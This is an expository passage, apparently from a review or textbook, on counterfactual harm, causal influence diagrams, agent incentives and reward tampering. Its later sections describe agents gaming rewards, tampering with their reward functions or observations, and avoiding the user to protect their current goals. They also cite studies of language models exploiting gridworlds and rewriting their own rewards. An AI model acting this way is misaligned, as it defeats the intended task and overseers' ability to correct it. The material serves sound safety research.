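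Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, add a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, although the $10 would always leave Alice better off. It shrinks the investment, or cancels it if the penalty is large enough, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never lowers her expected return, but it acts cautiously only if its aversion to harm is strong. Multiplying by 20 raises the expected return by $1,900 and causes an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant switches to the certain $10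 only when λ is above about 12.

### What a reward for outcomes alone cannot do

A designer could try to avoid counterfactuals by giving an ordinary reward function an extra penalty for deaths on drug B, but this works only while drug B is the one that kills. Suppose the drugs' effects were swapped, so that drug A cured 80 per cent of patients and killed the rest, while drug B cured 60 per cent and had no effect on the rest. Both survival rates would still be 80 per cent, but the penalty would now steer the agent towards drug A, which kills. Retraining would not help, because neither the reward function nor the survival rates would have changed.

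Richens and his co-authors prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Suppose there are at least two alternatives to the default, and that no action is so attractive that the person would prefer it whatever the outcomes. Then for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes respond to actions makes a strictly harmful policy optimal. For any λ above 0, no such change makes a strictly harmful policy optimal under the harm-penalised objective.

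The theorem proves that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. The comparison also favours the harm-penalised agent by assuming that this agent knows the new SCM. An agent that knew only the survival rates after the swap could not calculate the new harms either. So the theorem shows that an agent needs knowledge of mechanisms to avoid harm reliably, but it does not show how the agent would get that knowledge.

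To see how much the penalty matters in practice, Richens and his co-authors applied it to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model, derived from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, predicts how much a given daily dose reduces symptoms. They used a dose of zero as the default.

- The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg.
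- A lower dose could halve the expected harm while giving up 0.2 per cent of the average effect.
- Giving up 2 per cent of the effect could reduce the expected harm by 90 per cent.

These are large reductions in harm for a small loss of effect, but they depend on the form of the model as well as the trial data. The model adds the same random noise to a patient's symptoms at every dose, so the noise cancels in a comparison of two doses for the same patient. A different mechanism could fit the same data and give different estimates of harm.

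Penalising variance is a sensible factual objective that can increase harm. In the same model, it also led to lower, less harmful doses, because outcomes varied more at higher doses. The researchers then altered the model so that outcomes varied widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses. In the altered model, an agent that penalised variance chose a dose with a smaller average effect and more expected harm than the dose that maximised the average effect.

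### Which counterfactual losses data can evaluate

Koch and Imai ask which counterfactual losses an analyst can use without knowing the mechanism. They assume strong ignorability, which combines ignorability with positivity. Their answer, in the June 2026 revision of their paper, is that data identify the difference in risk between every two policies if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it has the form

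ℓ(d; y_0, …, y_{K−1}) = c(y_0, …, y_{K−1}) + Σ_k w_k(d, y_k).

Each term w_k depends on the decision and on just one potential outcome. The term c can combine the potential outcomes in any way but does not depend on the decision.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The expectation of each w_k depends only on the distribution of one potential outcome, which the data supply. The expectation of c may be unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the comparison.

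A swap of patients gives the idea for the other direction. Take one always survivor and one never survivor, and replace them with one responder and one harmed patient. In both pairs, exactly one patient survives with treatment and exactly one survives without, so no trial can detect the swap. If data identify the difference in risk, the swap must not change it. Writing Δ for the loss from treating a patient minus the loss from not treating them, this requires

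Δ(always) + Δ(never) = Δ(responder) + Δ(harmed).

If the loss counts deaths, both sides are 0. If killing a patient counts twice as much as failing to save one, the left side is still 0 but the right side is −1 + 2 = 1, so we cannot evaluate this loss from the data. For more decisions and outcomes, Koch and Imai use linear algebra to show that if every such swap leaves a function's average unchanged, the function must be a sum of functions of single potential outcomes. They then get the additive form by taking c to be the loss from one reference decision.

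Savage's regret is additive, with c = max_k y_k. Data are therefore enough to rank policies by expected regret, but generally not to determine how large the regret is, because that requires an additive form without c.

Under the doubled penalty for killing, the results of the earlier trial do not determine whether to treat. In that trial, 60 per cent of patients survived with treatment and 50 per cent without. If a share s of the patients are responders, the harmed share is s − 0.1, and the net value of treating everyone is s − 2(s − 0.1) = 0.2 − s. Since s can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, this value lies between 0.1 and −0.3. Under monotonicity, s would be 0.1 and treating everyone would have a positive net value. Koch and Imai prove that when outcomes are binary and every unit's outcomes are monotone in the decision, every counterfactual loss is additive.

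### Two options and three

When there are only two decisions, an additive loss can do no more than a standard loss. The only comparison is between decision 1 and decision 0, and under an additive loss the difference between them is f_1(Y(1)) − f_0(Y(0)). The standard loss f_d(Y(d)) gives the same difference, so it ranks all policies in the same way. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient therefore has little to gain from a counterfactual loss that can be evaluated from data.

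This no longer holds with three decisions. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrestee, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial, which always prevents crime. Forty per cent of arrestees would commit no crime if released, and 45 per cent would commit none under supervision. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention. It also includes the judge's regret for unnecessary harshness. Detaining someone adds r for each milder option that would have prevented crime, and supervising someone who would have been safe to release adds r/10.

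This regret depends on one potential outcome at a time, so the loss is additive. Without regret, detention is best. As r rises, supervision becomes best at about 0.35 and release at 0.5. Comparing two cities at r = 0.4 shows why no standard loss can always match this judge's decisions. The first is the city in the example. In the second, only 20 per cent of arrestees would commit no crime if released, and everything else is the same.

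| Decision | Loss without regret, first city | Loss with regret, first city | Loss with regret, second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Supervision | 0.58 | 0.596 | 0.588 |
| Detention | 0.30 | 0.640 | 0.560 |

The judge prefers supervision to detention in the first city but reverses that preference in the second. Yet each decision has the same results in both cities. A standard loss uses only those results, so it must rank the two decisions the same way in both cities. The judge's ranking changes because there is less reason to regret detention in the second city, where fewer people would have been safe to release.

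Koch and Imai also consider a judge who adds a penalty for releasing someone who would commit a crime if released but not if supervised. The penalty depends on these two potential outcomes jointly. In their example, 25 per cent of arrestees are of this kind, but the crime rates under each decision are consistent with any share from 5 to 45 per cent. The loss is not additive, and the judge could not evaluate it from data.

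### Are such preferences coherent?

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that penalising harm can produce absurd advice. A player must fire one of two guns, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. If the guns' results are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would otherwise have lived. When killing counts twice as much as saving, the value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so a player following the rule would keep the more dangerous gun.

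They fix this by treating the result of each gun as random even for a given player. The player first calculates the probability of surviving with each gun and only then applies the asymmetric weights, which gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84 in favour of switching. They would handle two snakebite antidotes differently if each failed in patients with a particular genetic condition. In that case the potential outcomes are properties of the patients, and switching would sacrifice some people to save others.

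Koch and colleagues reply that the roulette numbers look reasonable in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail. Bail prevents slightly more rearrests than it causes, but a judge wary of harm by the state might still prefer release. Koch and colleagues also object that the proposed remedy can be written in more than one way. Two formulas can give the same payoffs whenever each outcome is 0 or 1, but lead to opposite choices once the player inserts probabilities.

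Koch and colleagues' main result is that, when an option includes the decision and all the potential outcomes, preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if they maximise some expected counterfactual utility. These axioms are the usual test of coherent preferences under risk. They require that a decision-maker can compare any two options, that preferences never run in a circle, that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them, and that preferences are continuous in the probabilities. If the decision-maker is also indifferent to how the potential outcomes are correlated, the utility is additive.

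Preferences among options can still be circular when the options are just the treatments and their results. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three treatments for latent tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
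| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (rank 2), 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (rank 3), 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

A doctor might switch to a new treatment whenever it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them. Whatever the correlation between outcomes, this rule favours strong antibiotics over none and weak antibiotics over strong ones. But it also favours no antibiotics over weak ones, because leaving the patient untreated gives a better result than weak antibiotics with a probability of at least 2/3. The average rank of the outcomes is 3.5 for all three options, so a doctor who compared average ranks would be indifferent.

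Koch and colleagues answer that each pair is a separate decision with its own unchosen outcomes, and that a single utility over all three treatments cannot produce a circle. They are right, but the ranking of two treatments may then depend on whether the third is available. Suppose the outcomes are independent and the doctor scores each treatment by how many of the other two it would beat. Giving no treatment ranks first with an average score of 1.11, followed by strong antibiotics with 1 and weak antibiotics with 0.89. If weak antibiotics become unavailable, the doctor prefers strong antibiotics to no treatment, because they beat it with probability 7/12.

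So the charge of incoherence fails only for someone who accepts that outcomes that never happened are part of what the decision-maker is choosing. People who think only the patient's actual health matters have no reason to accept this.

### The dispute over harm in medicine

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls the use of counterfactual criteria in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". In its example, treatment raises the recovery rate from 21 to 49 per cent. The trial data are consistent with treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 21 per cent of patients, meaning those who would recover only if untreated, but Dawid and Senn think a doctor has no use for that range. Treating everyone produces the most recoveries, so any criterion that recommends something else leaves more people ill. They also doubt that there is a definite group of harmed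 patients, unless each patient's condition fully determines the result of each treatment.

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud separate counterfactual harm, which depends on unobservable patient types, from interventionist harm, a reduction in expected utility that experiments can measure. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), they argue that both analyses always agree about harm, and that their users will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". When benefit and harm have equal weight, the analyses agree because benefit minus harm is the average effect. The roulette case shows that decisions can differ when harm has more weight than benefit.

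Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl object to making such decisions without considering counterfactuals. They describe a treatment that has the same average effect on men and women but harms only men. A trial alone could not reveal this difference, but combining it with records of what people choose for themselves sometimes can. The following figures, in percentages of each sex, show how.

| | Men | Women |
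|---|---|---|
| Recover if everyone is on treatment (trial) | 49 | 49 |
| Recover if nobody is on treatment (trial) | 21 | 21 |
| Choose treatment and recover | 49 | 19 |
| Choose treatment and do not recover | 21 | 51 |
| Decline treatment and recover | 21 | 21 |
| Decline treatment and do not recover | 9 | 9 |

If all men took the treatment, 49 per cent would recover, all of them men who choose it. The men who decline it would therefore not recover with it, but some of them, 21 per cent of all men, recover without it. The treatment would harm this 21 per cent. If all women took the treatment, 49 per cent would also recover, but only 19 per cent of women both choose it and recover. The other 30 per cent must be women who decline, and since only 30 per cent of women decline, all of them would recover with treatment. If no women took it, 21 per cent would recover, all of them women who decline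 it, so no woman who chooses treatment would recover without it. The treatment therefore harms no women.

This example shows that data can sometimes reveal harm, but a doctor who can ask patients what they want does not need a counterfactual loss to act on it. Dawid and Senn treat a patient's preference as one more characteristic to condition on, and here it is informative, as intention was in the greedy casino. Men who want the treatment recover 70 per cent of the time with it and never without it, while men who don't want it recover 70 per cent of the time without it and never with it. Respecting each man's wishes would raise the men's recovery rate from 49 to 70 per cent, and is also the choice that minimises a standard loss.

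Disagreement remains if the doctor can't find out what each man wants. Treating all men saves 49 per cent of them and harms 21 per cent. Someone who gives each harmed man more than 49/21, or about 2.3, times the weight of each man saved would withhold the treatment, and 28 more men in every hundred would fail to recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. Koch and colleagues reply that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utility to hold. Both points seem right to the extent that the choice of weights is a moral one, but anyone who puts a heavy weight on harm should know how many fewer men would recover as a result.

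When the data give only a range for each policy's value, some researchers choose the policy whose worst case is best. In the trial with survival rates of 60 and 50 per cent and a doubled penalty for killing, treatment could be worth as little as −0.3, so this rule would withhold it, even though the treatment may harm nobody. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the approach can be conservative and may fail to recommend anything. It also would not distinguish between drugs A and B, because trials give both the same range.

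### The choice of baseline, and pre-emption

Even with a complete SCM, the amount of harm depends on what the outcome is compared with. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes accounts that compare patients with how they would otherwise have been, accounts that compare them with how they were before, and accounts that use no baseline. The first kind, the counterfactual account, still requires a choice of which alternative "otherwise" refers to. Richens and his co-authors suggest comparing with a placebo when judging a medicine and with standard clinical practice when judging negligence.

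The choice of default can reverse a ranking. Compared with no treatment, drug A harms nobody and drug B harms 10 per cent of patients. Now suppose that drug B is the standard treatment and so becomes the default. If the two drugs' effects are independent, drug A harms the 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of patients who would live on drug B but die on drug A. Drug B harms nobody compared with itself, so an agent that penalises harm will now prefer it. Using current practice as the default therefore biases the agent towards current practice, whatever its faults. A fixed default does at least rule out the circle in the tuberculosis example, because it gives each treatment a single score.

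Pre-emption is a problem for any account that defines harm only by whether the person would have been better off without the action. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a fatal injection, and a second nurse would have given the same injection if the first had not. The patient would have died either way, so the formula for h gives a harm of 0. An agent that used this formula would count no harm in doing anything to a person that somebody else would otherwise have done.

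*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead defines harm through causation. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of utility, unless the alternative would have been worse still. The paper's test for causation can hold other facts fixed, such as the second nurse doing nothing, so the first nurse's injection counts as the cause of death. The alternative would have been equally bad but no worse, so the injection harms the patient.

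This gives the expected answer about the nurse, but it requires a default level of utility, another baseline that people can dispute. Richens and his co-authors reply that their own approach can handle pre-emption by tracing the path through which an action affects a person. They also claim that the rival definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions, and point out that it works only in simple models. They could not apply it to their aripiprazole model, where the dose and the symptoms vary continuously.

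## What an agent has reason to influence, its reward included

An objective determines what an agent maximises but not how. An agent that earns a reward for each click on a post could show users what already interests them, or it could change what interests them. A designer who knows the causal graph can often tell in advance which variables the agent could benefit from influencing, and these may include the agent's own reward function.

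### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises. Chance nodes represent everything else. Arrows into chance and utility nodes have their usual causal meaning. An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

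Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what an optimal agent will do. The paper's structural causal influence model adds independent background variables to the diagram and an equation for every node except the decision. The agent's policy supplies the missing equation, and the result is an ordinary SCM.

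### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to another value would change the decision in some situation u. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. In one example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects the grade, but gender affects none of these.

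To find out whether a diagram allows a response incentive on X, an analyst takes two steps:

1. Remove the information link from every observation that cannot help the agent.
2. Check whether a directed path still leads from X to the decision. A response incentive is possible exactly when one does.

An observation cannot improve an agent's decision if the decision and the agent's other observations block every path between the observation and the utilities that the decision affects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. Also giving the program an estimate of walking distance that the tracker calculated from the same step count would not improve the recommendation.

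In the university's diagram, gender loses its link to the prediction but high school does not, so a path remains from race through high school to the prediction. The most accurate program may therefore give some applicants a different prediction than it would have if their race had been different, even though it has no direct access to anyone's race. Withholding the high school from the program removes this path. In other systems, a response incentive is desirable. For example, a designer would want an agent to respond to its shutdown button.

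### Instrumental control incentives

A second kind of incentive concerns what the agent has reason to change through its decision. Suppose a program chooses posts to maximise clicks, and the posts can also change users' opinions. The following figures are invented.

| Posts shown | Users with extreme opinions afterwards | Click rate, moderate users | Click rate, extreme users | Overall click rate |
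|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Polarising | 60% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The program shows polarising posts. If users' opinions were as they would be under neutral posts, the click rate for polarising posts would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is lower than the 0.41 for neutral posts. Polarising posts are therefore the better choice only because they make users more extreme.

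The formal definition uses the same comparison. Let X_d be the potential response of X to decision d, meaning the value X would take if the agent chose d. Let U_{X_d} be the utility if the agent follows its policy but X takes the value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U] under every optimal policy, where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. In the example, X is opinion, d is showing neutral posts, and the two expected utilities are 0.36 and 0.66.

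A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Users' opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path, but their original opinions do not, because the program cannot affect them, even though it would benefit from doing so.

Everitt and his co-authors suggest rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of each user's original opinions. If 10 per cent of users were extreme to begin with, the prediction would be 0.41 for neutral posts and 0.36 for polarising ones, so the program would show neutral posts. Path-specific objectives, which a later section covers, extend this approach of leaving one causal path out of the score. The model must predict what users would click if they still held their original opinions. Training it on users whose opinions had already shifted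 would bring the incentive back. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect, since the redesign only removes the program's incentive to change them.

The figure of 0.36 combines the opinions produced by one kind of post with clicks on the other kind. An experimenter could measure it directly by sending different inputs to the two mechanisms, as in the speeding-ticket audit. Without such an experiment, the calculation assumes that the background variables behind opinions and clicks are independent.

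### What a diagram can rule out

If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, the agent cannot gain anything by influencing X, whatever the equations are. Even if such a path exists, the agent may have no incentive to influence X. If extreme and moderate users clicked at the same rates, for example, the diagram could stay the same, but the incentive to influence opinions would disappear. The theorem guarantees only that some model with that diagram has the incentive. The diagram also gives no information about an incentive's strength.

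Ruling out an incentive also depends on the diagram being right about which arrows are missing. *Agent Incentives* points out that designers know some of this because they chose what the agent observes and what it maximises. They know much less about how posts affect people.

Designers can use the criterion to compare training methods. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action. The paper proves that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on each of them.

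When several agents interact, an intervention on one may lead the others to change their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) models this with structural causal games, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. It distinguishes interventions that agents know about when choosing their policies from interventions made after they have chosen. In the paper's example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm sees only whether the worker went to university. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 3.5. If a lottery with even odds decides who goes to university, a firm that knows this learns nothing from a degree and hires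 everyone, so the worker's expected payoff rises to 4.25. If the firm does not know about the lottery and still hires only graduates, the expected payoff falls to 1.75. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the structural models to decisions that recur over time, but so far only for a single agent.

### Rocks and diamonds

In most reinforcement learning systems the reward function is a computer program, and a capable agent might find a way to change it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) begin with the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one. One condition is usually that the agent does not edit the program or interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with its reward function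 if it influences the function by violating one of these conditions. An agent that games its reward instead exploits a flaw in the reward function without interfering with the reward process.

Their main example is a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants it to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step the agent receives the reward

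R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two reward parameters, θ_diamond and θ_rock, is either −1 or +1 and has its own tile. When the agent steps on that tile, the parameter changes sign. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values.

| Situation | θ_rock | θ_diamond | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
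| At the start | +1 | −1 | rocks |
| After visiting the user | −1 | +1 | diamonds |
| After avoiding the user and switching the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | rocks and diamonds |

The user expects the agent not to walk around the user tile or step on the parameter tiles. But a standard agent, which maximises the total reward it receives, sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

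The diagram of this gridworld contains a path from the agent's action through the reward parameters to later rewards. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward along a different path, through the positions of the rocks and diamonds. Using the first path counts as tampering only if the parameter tiles are regarded as a reward function. If they were described as ordinary tiles, the same behaviour would just be a good way to earn points.

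### Judging the future by the current reward function

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent able to rewrite its own code should evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. Let S_t be the state at step t and Θ_t the reward function in place at that step. At step k, the agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

with both sums over all later steps t. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Switching a parameter no longer earns anything directly, because the current function scores the future either way.

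But the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function is in place by then, so it might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. How the agent treats its reward function depends on whether it plans for this inconsistency.

An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function has a reason to protect the current one. At the start, the function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, its reward function will change and it will start gathering diamonds, which the current function penalises. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. In the diagram, the incentive follows a path from the present action to the later reward function, then to the later action, and finally to the state that the current function will score.

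An agent that ignores the inconsistency chooses each action as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. This removes the path through the later reward function from the diagram, so the agent has no reason to protect or change that function. In the gridworld, it does not avoid the user or switch the parameters. It passes the user, its reward function changes, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

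This success depends partly on the layout, because the user stands right next to the agent's starting tile, on the direct way out. The agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent might gather rocks indefinitely. It would also have no reason to go around a parameter tile on its shortest route.

The results for both agents depend on assumptions, which correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams:

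- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, other people can read the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like, because the agent could then gain by changing it.
- **Uninformative.** The reward function provides no information about how the world will change. This fails if the way a user corrects the function reveals something useful about the environment.
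- **State-based.** The reward for a step depends on the state at that step, not on which reward function is in place then. This fails if the current function gives a reward for having a particular reward function later.

Under all three assumptions, an agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have a reason to influence that function only to preserve it. An agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence it at all, even under just the private and state-based assumptions. The choice between the two agents depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental changes to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. Everitt and his co-authors suggest that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best known actions would follow, may naturally ignore changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions that actually follow, may plan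 for them.

### Learning the intended reward directly

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can't prepare for them. In direct learning, the agent instead treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses what the user does or says as evidence about it. It updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule and maximises the expected intended reward.

Suppose the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that a visit to the user gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Without a visit, bringing either object to the goal area has an expected value of 0. After a visit, bringing the object the user asks for has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The agent in the gridworld therefore goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by stepping on the parameter tiles, because a switch it caused itself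 is not evidence of what the user wants.

The agent also cannot plan to reach a convenient conclusion. Before the visit, the probability it expects to assign to diamonds afterwards is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as if it stayed away. A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

Under versions of the three assumptions that apply to the user's evidence, the only reason a direct learning agent can have to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

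Direct learning also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible user action under each possible intended reward. Nobody observes the intended reward, so the agent cannot learn the likelihood from its data, and the designer has to specify it. A common choice assumes that users act roughly rationally to get what they want. This assumption works badly if the agent has interfered with the evidence, and an agent with a wrong likelihood may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual reward function, covered in the next section, is also uninfluenceable but does not need this likelihood.

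### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can also tamper with the information its reward function receives, without changing the function itself. In another version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four tiles near the agent. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

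Evaluating the future with the current reward function would not prevent this, because the function never changes. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that predicts its observations well must track where the real diamonds are, since it may later remove the pictures. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when those beliefs are the internal state of a neural network.

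### Evidence from language models

Language models have made these problems a more practical concern. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that training methods increasingly use models to evaluate their own outputs, which could let the models control their reward. In a causal diagram of such a method, the model's grade lies on the path from its output to its reward. Tampering is also harder to notice in text than in a gridworld, because a model could learn phrasings that raise its grades without improving its answers.

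*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on text versions of nine older safety gridworlds, which did not include rocks-and-diamonds. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the rewards. The study recorded both the observed reward and a hidden score for how well the model did what the designers intended.

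In the gridworld closest to tampering, the agent waters tomatoes. If it steps on a bucket, every tomato looks watered, which raises the observed reward but not the hidden score.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

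Three of the models received more reward than they had earned by watering. But none came near the available reward of 55, so they were not exploiting the bucket consistently. They also had not been told to water tomatoes, and some of their visits to the bucket may have been exploration or confusion.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of the missing instructions in a boat race, where agents can collect points by moving back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause of the failures. However, the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

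The training experiments are stronger evidence of gaming. They used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the gridworlds. Before training, the models had low observed rewards and low hidden scores, with no gap of this kind between the two. After training on the boat race, the two largest models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In another gridworld, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The models found an easy source of reward early and stopped exploring before they discovered the intended behaviour. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. These experiments show that training can produce gaming, but they do not show that it produces tampering,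 because the tomato gridworld was not among the four.

The most direct evidence of tampering comes from an older study, in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) notes that this happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, and that neither retraining the models not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review also cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training. It rates Bondarenko and colleagues' 2025 study of gaming by reasoning models as only "weakly plausible" evidence, partly because of questionable prompts and an imprecise definition of gaming.

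Good behaviour in such tests can also be misleading. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, a tile may shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewards agents that do not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

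## Rewards taken from a world in which the agent acted differently

Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function is on a sheet of paper in an envelope. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare three versions of this instruction:

- Maximise the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can try to find out what was on the paper, but it cannot change it.
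- Maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now. The agent can write down a function that is easy to maximise and put that in the envelope.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still swap the paper, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

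The instruction about the past also prevents cheating, but it requires people to settle on a reward function before the agent starts. Under the counterfactual instruction, the reward function can still reflect an hour of further thought, because the agent has to predict what people would have written after that hour.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and his co-authors develop the idea with the example of a child choosing a career. The child will end up with either a reward function for becoming a banker or one for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function. The child asks one parent which function applies, and that parent's answer settles the question.

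A reward-learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after every complete history h of actions and observations. An environment μ fixes how likely each observation is after each action. In the example, it fixes what each parent would answer.

A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every complete history,

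P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Armstrong and his co-authors define a weaker property, which they call unriggability. A reward function assigns numbers to histories, so we can average several of them into one. A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect its own investigations to push its beliefs about the environment in a chosen direction. However, an unriggable process can be influenceable. In the child's case, which of these properties the process has depends on what the child believes about its parents.

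| The child's beliefs about the answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 1 | 0 | riggable |

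A child who knows that its parents disagree in this way chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother, because that leads to a reward of 10 rather than 1.

With independent parents, the process is influenceable because the parents disagree in some environments. Consider an environment where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The mother's answer would make the child certain of the banker function, so banker must be the correct function in every environment consistent with her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, the father's answer would make doctor the correct function in this environment. Both cannot be correct, so no probabilities P(R | μ) fit the process.

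### Manipulation that leaves the odds unchanged

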